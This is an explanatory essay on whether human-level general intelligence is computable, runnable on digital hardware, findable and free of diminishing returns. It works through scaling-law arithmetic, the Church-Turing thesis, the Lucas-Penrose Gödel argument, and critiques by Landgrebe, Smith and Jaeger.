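# Whether general intelligence can be built on digital computers without diminishing returns

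## What the assumption says and what it takes for granted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI companies hope to build one within a decade, and much forecasting, investment and safety research rests on the same four assumptions: general intelligence is an algorithm, ordinary digital computers can run it, people or machines can find the design, and further work on the design will keep producing worthwhile improvements. It is a mistake to accept or reject these assumptions as a package, as people tend to do, because someone who is sure that intelligence is an algorithm can coherently deny that work on the algorithm will keep producing such improvements.

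### Terms

Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, have in mind a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says in his 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the term is weakly defined, and uses it for a system that handles "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields".

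Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, objects to the word "general". He argues that people are not general intelligences, so a machine could match a person without being generally intelligent. Mathematics gives this objection some support. Genewein and colleagues use a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is provably not computable, so no machine can be perfectly general in this sense. No person is either, and the dispute that matters here is about intelligence in the human range.

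An algorithm is a finite program that follows definite steps. A trained neural network counts as one even though nobody wrote its billions of internal numbers (its parameters) by hand, because a computer uses ordinary arithmetic to calculate each output from them. A task is computable if some program could do it given enough time and memory, and tractable if someone could actually obtain the time and memory it needs. Digital hardware means machines that compute with discrete symbols at finite precision, such as today's chips. The design parameters are whatever a designer can change: the size of the model, the data and computing power ("compute") used to train it, the compute it uses to answer, the number of copies, the architecture and the training method.

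### Four claims

1. Computability: some program, if it ran, would show human-level general intelligence.
2. Hardware: digital machines can run such a program at a cost someone can pay.
3. Search: the design is simple enough for people or machines to find.
4. Returns: the gains from improving the design do not fall off.

To refute computability, a critic has to show that people do something no program can do, and that it matters for performance on cognitive tasks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) fairly summarizes the argument it rejects, which is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. It replies that AGI would require models of systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Much then depends on whether building AGI requires a model of a brain, or of anything like one. A program that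 reached the same performance another way would establish the claim without modelling any biology. On the premise that physical systems are computable, Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, though they note that the physicist Roger Penrose disputes it.

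The hardware claim involves money and physics. Developers have the complete code of an AI system, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, it can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. But the claim would fail if even the most efficient adequate program needed more operations, memory traffic or energy than anyone could supply. Dettmers's 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* starts from what he calls the physical reality of computation. In a debate that the investment firm FirstMark published as *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he argued that moving data through memory is a bottleneck and that the chips will not improve meaningfully. Dan Fu of the company Together AI replied that current chips still have a lot of unused capacity. Neither argument is about whether general intelligence is computable. The hardware claim also needs a date, because a program too expensive for anyone to run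 in 2026 may be affordable by 2036.

A different objection to digital machines concerns agency. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) contrasts computers, which separate software from hardware almost completely, with organisms, which build their own working parts, and concludes that nothing running on a digital stored-program computer can be a proper agent. That may be right, but it would rule out AGI on such computers only if matching people on cognitive tasks requires that kind of agency, which is a further, contestable premise.

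The assumption also requires that someone can find the right program, which could exist and take few resources to run without ever being found. This search claim fails if working designs contain so much information, or are so rare among the candidates, that no feasible amount of research or training would find one. People who speak of a "complexity brake" on understanding the brain have a similar worry. It is unclear how much people must find themselves, because engineers write a fairly short training procedure and the computer then finds the parameters. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that today's recipe will not reach AGI as it stands. The missing pieces they list include learning continually after training and making robust decisions in interactive settings. The search is therefore unfinished, but we can infer little from this about how much of it is left.

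The claim that returns don't diminish is the easiest to test, since one can plot performance against some input. On the most literal reading, it has already failed. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows, and in these formulas each equal increase reduces error by less than the one before.

The hardware claim presupposes computability, because a digital machine can't run an uncomputable design. The returns claim doesn't depend on either. Returns might stay steady for decades on systems that never become general, or they might fall steeply even if the work eventually produces a general system.

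### What people mean by diminishing returns

At least four different things go by this name, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

In the textbook sense, diminishing returns means that each further unit of input adds less than the one before. A logarithm has diminishing returns in this sense, but it still grows without limit.

A hard ceiling is a level that no amount of input gets past. Both features appear in the standard scaling law, which Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes as

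$$L(C) \approx E + K C^{-\kappa},$$

where $L$ is a language model's loss (its average error in predicting text), $C$ is training compute, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. More compute pushes the loss towards the floor $E$ and never below it. It is tempting to read $E$ as a limit on intelligence. On the usual interpretation, though, it measures how unpredictable the text itself is, so a model sitting exactly at the floor would predict as well as any predictor could. Nothing in the formula puts that point below human ability.

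Ideas can also get harder to find, so that each improvement in method takes more research effort than the last. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Research can get harder in this way even if the curve of loss against compute doesn't change.

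Finally, a project can run out of money even if every dollar brings the same return. It can also continue despite steeply falling technical returns if its revenue grows faster than its costs. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes roughly this point: financial returns may rise very quickly with quality even where quality rises slowly with resources.

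Of these four, only a ceiling below human level would make AGI impossible. Running out of money could also stop the work, but a cheaper method or a richer sponsor could restart it.

### A worked example

Suppose that error falls as a power of some input $x$, with any floor left out for simplicity:

$$e(x) = k\,x^{-a}.$$

To halve the error, multiply the input by whatever number $m$ satisfies $k(mx)^{-a} = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^{-a}$. The $k$ and the $x$ cancel, which leaves $m^a = 2$, and so

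$$m = 2^{1/a}.$$

With $a = 0.3$, the multiple is about 10. With $a = 0.05$, it is $2^{20}$, or about a million. The same multiple applies again at each further halving, so two halvings take about 100 times the original input when $a = 0.3$ and about a trillion times when $a = 0.05$.

Forethought takes the smaller exponent from results in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, in which cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, speaking to 80,000 Hours, called this a pretty bad scaling relationship. He said the field has managed one such halving, a second would take another millionfold increase, and at the third it is probably "game over". Forethought interprets better algorithms as lowering the constant $k$ but leaving the exponent $a$ unchanged, so each improvement still takes the same proportional increase in compute.

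Now let the input grow exponentially, by a factor $g$ each year, so that $x(t) = x_0 g^t$. Then

$$e(t) = k\,x_0^{-a}\,g^{-at},$$

and the error shrinks by the same percentage every year. It halves every $\log 2 / (a \log g)$ years. Two growth rates are worth trying. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Effective compute, which also counts the gains from better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year on the estimate of Genewein and colleagues, who multiply 1.5 for better hardware by 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms and round down.

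| Exponent $a$ | Input needed to halve the error | Halving time, input growing 4× a year | Halving time, input growing 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 10 times | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times | 10 years | 6 years |

So progress per year can stay regular even when returns per unit of input are very poor, and the same record can look impressive to someone who tracks it by year but poor to someone who tracks it by spending. The regularity lasts only as long as the input keeps growing exponentially. With $a = 0.05$, a developer who each year added only as much compute as they had at the start would wait about a million years for the error to halve.

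Lu works out an intermediate case, in which the physical resources spent each year stay constant and only efficiency improves, doubling $\beta$ times a year. The share of the original excess loss (the part above the floor) that remains after $t$ years is

$$X(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\beta t} - 1}{\beta \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.063$, the value Lu uses for illustration, 86% of the excess remains after ten years without efficiency gains. If efficiency doubles every two years, 75% remains after the same period, and if it doubles every 16 months, 69% remains. At exponents this small, efficiency gains reduce the excess slowly unless spending grows too.

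All of this concerns prediction error, which is not the same as capability. A small drop in average error might mean little, or it might allow a proof to work that would otherwise fail at one step. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute would bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

### Why human level requires less than constant returns

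Human ability is a finite target, so a developer only needs the system to become good enough at some affordable quantity of inputs. The slope of the curve at that point or beyond it is irrelevant. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching human level required halving the error three times. With $a = 0.3$, that would take about a thousand times the present input, or three years of tenfold annual growth. With $a = 0.05$, it would take about $10^{18}$ times, or eighteen uninterrupted years of such growth, which is hard to believe. Marginal gains fall in both cases. Whether the target is within reach depends on the exponent, the distance to the target and the size of the budget, none of which can be inferred from diminishing returns alone.

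In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern makes a similar complaint about arguments from computational complexity, the theory of how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Gwern argues that people who infer from steep growth that AI must stay weak overlook extra resources, constant factors, and the possibility that a small advantage in intelligence could produce much better results.

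The cost of advancing the frontier also differs from the cost of staying at a level already reached. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a billion-dollar workload would cost about $250,000 six years later. A system that only just matched people and never improved could still become cheap enough to run in enormous numbers.

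Stronger assumptions about returns are needed for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea, and the philosopher David Chalmers later analysed it. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) holds that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Returns can fall without preventing such an explosion. In the growth model that Shah and colleagues use, progress can accelerate even as new ideas get steadily harder to find, provided that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software.

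### Where developers state the assumption

Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that one can apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and keep getting predictable gains. He is unusually frank in conceding that each additional unit of resources adds less intelligence, but he denies that there is a ceiling. He argues that investment remains worthwhile because the social and economic value of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential". The economic case rests on this claim, but the essay offers no data for it.

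Google DeepMind's safety paper is more careful and states its assumptions explicitly, two of which matter most here. "Current paradigm continuation" is the assumption that frontier AI will keep coming from the present approach of adding compute and data, using learning and search to exploit them, and improving algorithms. "No human ceiling" is the assumption that AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable people. Neither assumption rules out diminishing returns, and both take for granted that general intelligence is computable.

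Shah and colleagues name two developments that would falsify paradigm continuation. Progress might slow to an indefinite crawl before AI became capable of severe harm, or a new paradigm might displace the present one. They argue against a slowdown on the grounds that growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years, and that this growth will keep producing meaningful gains. They have detailed support for the claim about inputs, including a study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that examined power, chips, data and communication delays and found a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's feasible by 2030. Their claim that the gains will follow is mostly an inference from the track record. They say it would be surprising if scaling stopped working, and claim only "reasonable support". They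 argue against displacement by citing the money and expertise already invested in the current approach, the weak incentive to leave it while it delivers, and the lack of a mature rival, but acknowledge that exponentially rising costs strengthen the incentive to look for something cheaper.

Shah and colleagues argue that there is no human ceiling on AI ability, beginning with tasks on which machines are already superhuman. The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, a gap that implies an expected score of 98.8% for the machine. Machines also surpass humans at Go and at predicting protein structures. These examples show that human ability is no natural barrier on some well-defined tasks, but not whether the same is true of all tasks, so Shah and colleagues also cite a trend towards more general systems. More recent examples are closer to open-ended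 work, such as the AI runs cited by Genewein and colleagues that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at human level and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

That is weak support for a prediction, but the paper needs only a possibility serious enough to prepare for. According to the paper, its plan should also fail fairly gracefully if progress stalls, since a stall would remove much of the danger the plan is meant to address. A new paradigm would be worse because many of the plans would no longer fit, and the paper says the whole approach would have to be reconsidered.

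## Mathematical arguments on whether a program can be generally intelligent

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both assume that general intelligence is computable. The usual argument is that the brain is a physical system and computers can simulate physical systems. This doesn't follow from what the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, though many people think it does. Some steps of the argument are much better supported than others.

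### From calculation to brains

In 1936, when a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, Church and Turing wanted to define which functions such a person could work out by following rules, given unlimited paper and time. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out all of them. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) reviews the grounds for believing it. Nobody has found a counterexample, and four definitions of calculability that appeared independently in 1936 cover the same functions. Turing also argued from the limits of a human clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at once, changes one at a time, and has finitely many states of mind. A Turing machine can provably match any clerk with these limits, but the further claim that the limits capture everything we mean by calculation is not a theorem. Turing thought every argument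 for the thesis ultimately rested on intuition, though some logicians now think the thesis can be proved.

The Church-Turing thesis covers what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper, and nobody has shown that recognising a face or getting a joke can be done this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines the most common mistake, which is to argue that because the brain is a mechanism, the thesis implies that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. The thesis applies to a function only once someone has shown that a person could calculate it by rule, and whether a person could do so for most of what brains do is still disputed.

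Getting from mechanism to simulation requires a claim about physics. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) proposes that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. If physics is classical, an ordinary Turing machine cannot meet this standard, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space. The quantum computer can be faster than a Turing machine, but it computes no function on the whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot.

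Whether everything in nature has a finite-dimensional state space is another matter, and Deutsch left it open. He did find some support in the theory of black holes. If that theory is right, a system inside a surface of area $A$ has at most

$$N(A) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A c^3}{4 \hbar G}\right)$$

distinguishable states, where $c$ is the speed of light, $\hbar$ the reduced Planck constant and $G$ the gravitational constant. For a sphere about the size of a brain, the exponent is roughly $7 \times 10^{67}$, so a full description of one state could take about $10^{68}$ bits. The Earth has only about $10^{50}$ atoms. A finite number is all that computability requires, but this one shows how little computability promises about cost.

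Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three strengths of physical thesis. The modest one is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical computing device computes. The bold one is that it can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes. On the super-bold one it can calculate every physical aspect of any system's behaviour, including facts about its unlimited future. All three face mathematical counterexamples of uncertain physical relevance:

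- Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found in 1981 that a wave can start from computable conditions and evolve in a way no program can calculate. Nobody knows whether such starting conditions can physically occur.
- Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved in 2015 that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum material of a certain kind, whether there is a gap above its lowest energy level. This threatens only the super-bold thesis, because a computer might still simulate each material step by step.
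- István Németi and colleagues described a computer that stays on Earth while its user falls towards a rotating black hole, where the slowing of time would let the user receive the result of an infinite calculation.

None of this closely resembles a brain. Copeland and Shagrir see "not a shred of evidence" that the actual universe violates even the super-bold thesis, but they think it is too early to assert any of the three theses.

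The whole argument, with the standing of each step, is then:

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| A Turing machine can do any calculation that a person can do by rule | Thesis with very strong support |
| A universal quantum computer can simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space | Theorem |
| An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly | Theorem |
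| Every finite part of nature, including the brain, has such a state space | Conjecture about physics |
| An accurate simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would perform as well as the brain | Follows from what "accurate" means |

Piccinini is sceptical even of the bold thesis, because no Turing machine can reproduce a truly random process and a simulation of a chaotic system soon diverges from the original. Both points are correct, but neither is a strong objection to a program being generally intelligent. An engineer can attach a source of random numbers to a computer. Chaos would prevent anyone from forecasting a particular person's thoughts days ahead, but two physically identical brains would also diverge, and neither would be less intelligent for it. Piccinini's more interesting point is that the bold thesis, if true, would apply to stomachs and weather as well, so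 it can't show that thinking *is* computation. Thinking may not be computation, but a program could still match people at cognitive tasks.

A simpler argument supports most of the same conclusion without any physics. There are about $10^{20{,}000}$ possible text conversations of up to 10,000 characters in an alphabet of 100. For each point at which the machine has to answer, a table could list a reply as good as the best human expert's. A finite table is a program, however large it is, so it follows logically that some program matches people on tasks of limited length and finite precision. Nobody could build the table, but the argument shows that computability alone is a very weak claim. To refute it, a critic has to rely on abilities that go beyond any finite set of performances. Otherwise the critic is disputing one of the other claims, most often that people can find a compact program.

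### What neural networks can represent

Enthusiasts sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems instead, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues published in 1989. Choose any continuous function $f$, any closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs, and any error tolerance $\varepsilon$. Then there is a neural network with a single hidden layer that satisfies

$$\sup_{x \in K} \left\| f(x) - C\,\sigma(Ax + b) \right\| < \varepsilon .$$

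Here $A$, $b$ and $C$ contain the network's adjustable numbers, and $\sigma$ is a fixed continuous function, which can be almost anything except a polynomial. The network's error stays within the tolerance everywhere on $K$.

The universal approximation theorem rules out the objection that neural networks are too crude a form to express whatever function intelligence requires. It doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training would ever find the right weights. It also adds almost nothing to the case that intelligence is computable, since a sufficiently fine lookup table can approximate the same functions.

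In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the point about training and add two weaker ones. The first is that the theorem applies to a fixed domain, whereas living things face open and shifting ones. But human senses also have a limited range, so a bounded domain is not obviously a handicap. The second is that the theorem assumes a stable function, which may not exist for a changing world. However, a function can take recent history as input as well as the present moment, so the same fixed function can give different answers before and after the world changes.

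### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that minds exceed machines relies on unlimited abilities. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, concerns any formal system $S$ that contains a moderate amount of arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G(S)$ that amounts to "$S$ does not prove this sentence". If $S$ is consistent, it cannot prove $G(S)$, so $G(S)$ is true.

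Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used the theorem against the idea that the mind is a machine:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of a mathematician's mind.
2. The machine works by fixed rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system $S$.
3. If $S$ is consistent, the machine can never produce $G(S)$.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G(S)$ is true.
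5. So the mathematician can do something the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
6. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Giving the machine $G(S)$ as an extra axiom doesn't help, because that creates a new system with its own Gödel sentence.

Step 4 is where most critics think the argument fails. Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional,

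$$\text{if } S \text{ is consistent, then } G(S),$$

and the machine can prove that conditional too. To go further and assert $G(S)$ outright, the mathematician has to know that $S$ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if the mathematician's arithmetic really is $S$, the mathematician is in the same position as the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas in conversation before the paper even came out.

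Lucas replied that one can sometimes prove a system consistent by reasoning from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary number theory, though Lucas conceded that the wider reasoning must then be consistent as well. He also denied that people could be inconsistent machines, because classical logic lets one derive anything from a contradiction and people do not believe just anything. They treat their contradictions as mistakes and drop them. That is true, but a program can also revise what it has asserted after finding a contradiction, and neither a person nor a program might ever find an inconsistency that is hard enough to detect.

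Another reply, from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, is that the formal system behind a human mind, if there is one, might be so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. Lucas thought that colleagues and computers could help write it down, but somebody would still have to establish that the system was consistent. The philosopher D. Boyer objected that any person's output is finite, so a machine could reproduce it with a lookup table. Lucas replied that his argument concerns what a mind could do in principle. That may save the argument as philosophy of mind, but it then has no direct bearing on AGI, because no person's performance at cognitive tasks includes proving infinitely many theorems.

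The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair step 4 in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. In the summary that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from David Chalmers, the new version goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system $F$ captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So $F$ is sound, and so is $F'$, which is $F$ plus the statement "I am $F$".
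3. The mathematician therefore knows that $G(F')$ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, $F'$ cannot prove $G(F')$.
5. But on the original supposition, $F'$ captures whatever the mathematician can now establish, so it should be able to prove $G(F')$.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures the mathematician's reasoning.

Step 2 is now the weak point. Chalmers argues that believing one knows oneself to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, nothing in step 6 counts against machines in particular. The computer scientist Drew McDermott looked at how mathematicians actually behave. Alfred Kempe, for example, published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and its error went undetected until Percy Heawood found it in 1890. Penrose responded by separating correctable slips from truths that mathematicians hold to be "unassailable", and claimed soundness only for the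 latter. McDermott found this notion too vague to support the argument. It also looks circular, because without an independent test for what is unassailable, one can always say that an exposed error was never unassailable.

Logicians have mostly sided with the critics. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not refute mechanism, and presents general theorems implying that Lucas's arithmetic is inconsistent. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. He seems to have favoured the first option, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

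Penrose also argued that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that science will not understand it without a revolution in physics. His argument needs new physics because, as Deutsch proved, a computer that runs on existing quantum theory can calculate only what a Turing machine can. Apart from the Gödel argument, there is little reason to expect new physics in neurons, and Chalmers and McDermott both think the proposal loses most of its appeal once that argument fails.

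AI systems have proved results that had long defeated mathematicians, but this doesn't strictly refute Penrose. A result with a proof that a computer can check is a theorem of some formal system, and Penrose never denied that machines can produce those. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach each of them. The new proofs do undermine the practical conclusion that people drew from his argument, that mathematical discovery depends on an insight no program could have. If it did, we would expect programs to stall on the problems that had required the most insight from people, and they haven't. Mathematicians can do nearly all of their work within standard axioms, so a machine confined to those axioms could match them there even if Penrose were right about Gödel sentences.

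### Complex systems and non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no program will ever reproduce intelligent behaviour, however fast the computer. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith class human beings and their surroundings as complex systems because they evolve, stay far from equilibrium, have parts that depend on one another and on context, and lack a stable space of possible states. They hold that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. A partial model is not enough, in their view, because intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, and they cite how badly intoxication or psychiatric illness can disrupt it. They don't claim that the mind is non-physical or that it needs exotic physics.

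The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Let $\overline{X}$ be the average of some quantity over one long run of a process, and $\langle X \rangle$ its average over all possible runs. The process is ergodic, roughly, if

$$\overline{X} = \langle X \rangle .$$

In a non-ergodic process, the average over time can differ from the average across many runs, and what an observer sees depends on where the run started and what has happened since. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05$, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so over time a typical player's wealth is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ a round. After 100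 rounds, a $100 stake grows to about $13,150 on average across all players, but the median player has 52 cents and only about one player in seven is ahead.

They then apply the idea to machine learning. Training minimises a model's average error on $n$ examples,

$$\text{training error} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_n}{n},$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how far the model's answer to example number $i$ is from the right one. The standard guarantee that this error will stay low on new cases assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Human life doesn't oblige, because people and their circumstances keep changing. Landgrebe and Smith infer that nobody can adequately sample the distribution that human intelligence generates, and that good results in training never guarantee good results later.

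Landgrebe and Smith are right that non-ergodicity removes the guarantee that learning will succeed, but it doesn't guarantee failure. It is also a poor measure of how hard something is to learn. The gamble, for example, is non-ergodic, yet a short program models it perfectly, and a learner who watched a single player for a while could work out both multipliers and the odds. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, but that leaves their claim of impossibility without a formal proof.

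In a simpler example, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average over all runs is 50% heads, but each run settles at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. It is still very easy to learn, because five heads in a row favour the first coin by $9^5$, or about 59,000, to one. A run's past is therefore an excellent guide to its future, though it reveals little about other runs.

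#### Does a learner need a model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the simulation argument. First, the physical principle behind it is a conjecture, and existing physical models of nature are incomplete. Second, even if the principle holds, a simulation needs equations and a starting state, and nobody could measure the initial quantum state of the roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles in a brain and of the environment that constantly affects it. Third, an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one run of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

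The first answer is right, as the table above indicates. The second is a good objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to the way engineers build AI, because they don't write down the equations of a brain before building a language model.

A theorem about Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction addresses how far learning can go without a prior model. The method, in effect, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Hutter explains in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that its predictions converge on the true probabilities, which the predictor does not know in advance, provided the true distribution is computable. Ergodicity is not required. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, so their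 argument does not appear to rule out computability in this sense. Elsewhere in the paper they call processes that nobody can model "not computable", but they are using the word differently there.

Solomonoff's ideal predictor is uncomputable, so the theorem shows only that a learner needs no prior model in principle. It does not establish whether a learner that uses a feasible amount of computation could manage with the data people have. Hutter shows how to match any intelligent program of a given length and speed, using an enormous amount of computation, but he does not prove that such a program exists. He calls its existence an assumption at "the very basis of AI".

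That leaves the third answer, which would also rule out general intelligence in people. A person is also one run of a non-ergodic system and lacks a predictive model of an open environment. A perfect simulation of a person would have the same difficulties with the future and the same ways of coping with them, and it would not have to do better to match people.

#### Do people not also learn from a limited past?

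Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and this is what they mean by intelligence. But a brain has had a great deal of preparation, both from a lifetime of experience and from evolution, which shaped its structure in response only to past conditions. So a finite physical system can acquire, from a limited past, the ability to deal with much that is new. Engineers may not find another way to produce this ability, but the fact that the world changes doesn't make it impossible.

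People go on learning from each surprise, whereas many present systems have fixed parameters and can adapt only to what is in their current working context. Genewein and colleagues include continual learning among the pieces still missing. The argument from shifting distributions is therefore most convincing as a criticism of systems that stop learning.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, because a machine has produced a correct proof of an open problem, and that proof was not in its training material. They could reply that such a proof recombines familiar steps, but most human proofs do too.

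In their discussion they concede that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. They deny that anyone can obtain the relevant models in practice. This makes the phrase "mathematically impossible" in their abstract hard to defend. Their remaining claims are that people cannot find these models and that partial models will never be good enough. They accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and that the output of language models is useful in software engineering after careful review. How good a partial model can get is a matter for experiment, and they dispute the benchmark evidence on separate grounds.

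### Organisms and agency

The biologist Johannes Jaeger objects in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* that these arguments treat intelligence as a matter of inputs and outputs. He draws on earlier work with Andrea Roli and colleagues. A cell makes the proteins and membranes that keep it going, and those let it make more. Its basic goal, to stay alive, therefore comes from its own organisation. Even a bacterium swimming towards food acts on its own behalf in this sense, without thoughts or intentions. In Jaeger's view, an algorithm's goals always come from whoever supplied its instructions, data and objective.

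He adds that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and many problems have no clear definition, while algorithms operate in a "small world" of explicit, well-defined data. His definition of general intelligence has seven parts: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new representations of what one knows. He thinks only the first three can be formalized, and learning only partly. He concludes that algorithms may beat people at particular tasks but will never match their general intelligence. If anyone creates AGI, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

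Whether a program can be generally intelligent depends largely on the definition. If general intelligence includes goals that arise from keeping oneself alive, then a program on an ordinary computer lacks it almost by definition, whatever it can do. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) instead defines it as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information, without specifying a material or mechanism. Bakshi also warns against treating human beings, the only known example, as the definition. That warning seems right, and Bakshi is not readily optimistic about AGI, arguing that greater scale alone cannot produce it and listing 23 structural constraints that a general intelligence would have to satisfy.

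The claim about goals confuses where a goal came from with how well a system can pursue it. An accountant who would never have chosen to audit a shoe company can still do it well, and will set dozens of smaller goals along the way. A program given a broad instruction can do the same. It may not care about the result, and perhaps that matters a great deal for whether it has a mind or would ever resist its instructions, but it matters much less for whether the audit is correct.

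The small-world argument has a similar gap. Every operation inside a computer is well defined, but the laws governing the chemistry of a neuron may be just as well defined, and people still handle ambiguity. A precise training objective, such as predicting the next word, can also require a system to deal with ambiguous text, because the next word often depends on which of two meanings the writer intended. Jaeger would call success at this mimicry, on the grounds that the program's symbols refer to nothing outside it. He may be right about meaning, but if the mimicry held up across most or all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar and badly defined ones, the system would be an AGI in the sense that concerns developers and governments. His biological argument can't show whether mimicry can extend that far, because it is about how organisms come to have their abilities, not which other systems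 could have them.

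## Mathematical arguments on how hard the design is to find

The argument from a giant lookup table shows only that some program can match people on tasks of limited length. The practical questions are whether a far more compact program exists and whether anyone can find it in time. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. If the number of steps grows like $2^n$, the problem is still computable, but solving it soon takes too long as $n$ grows. At a billion billion steps a second, $2^{60}$ steps take about a second and $2^{100}$ take about 40,000 years.

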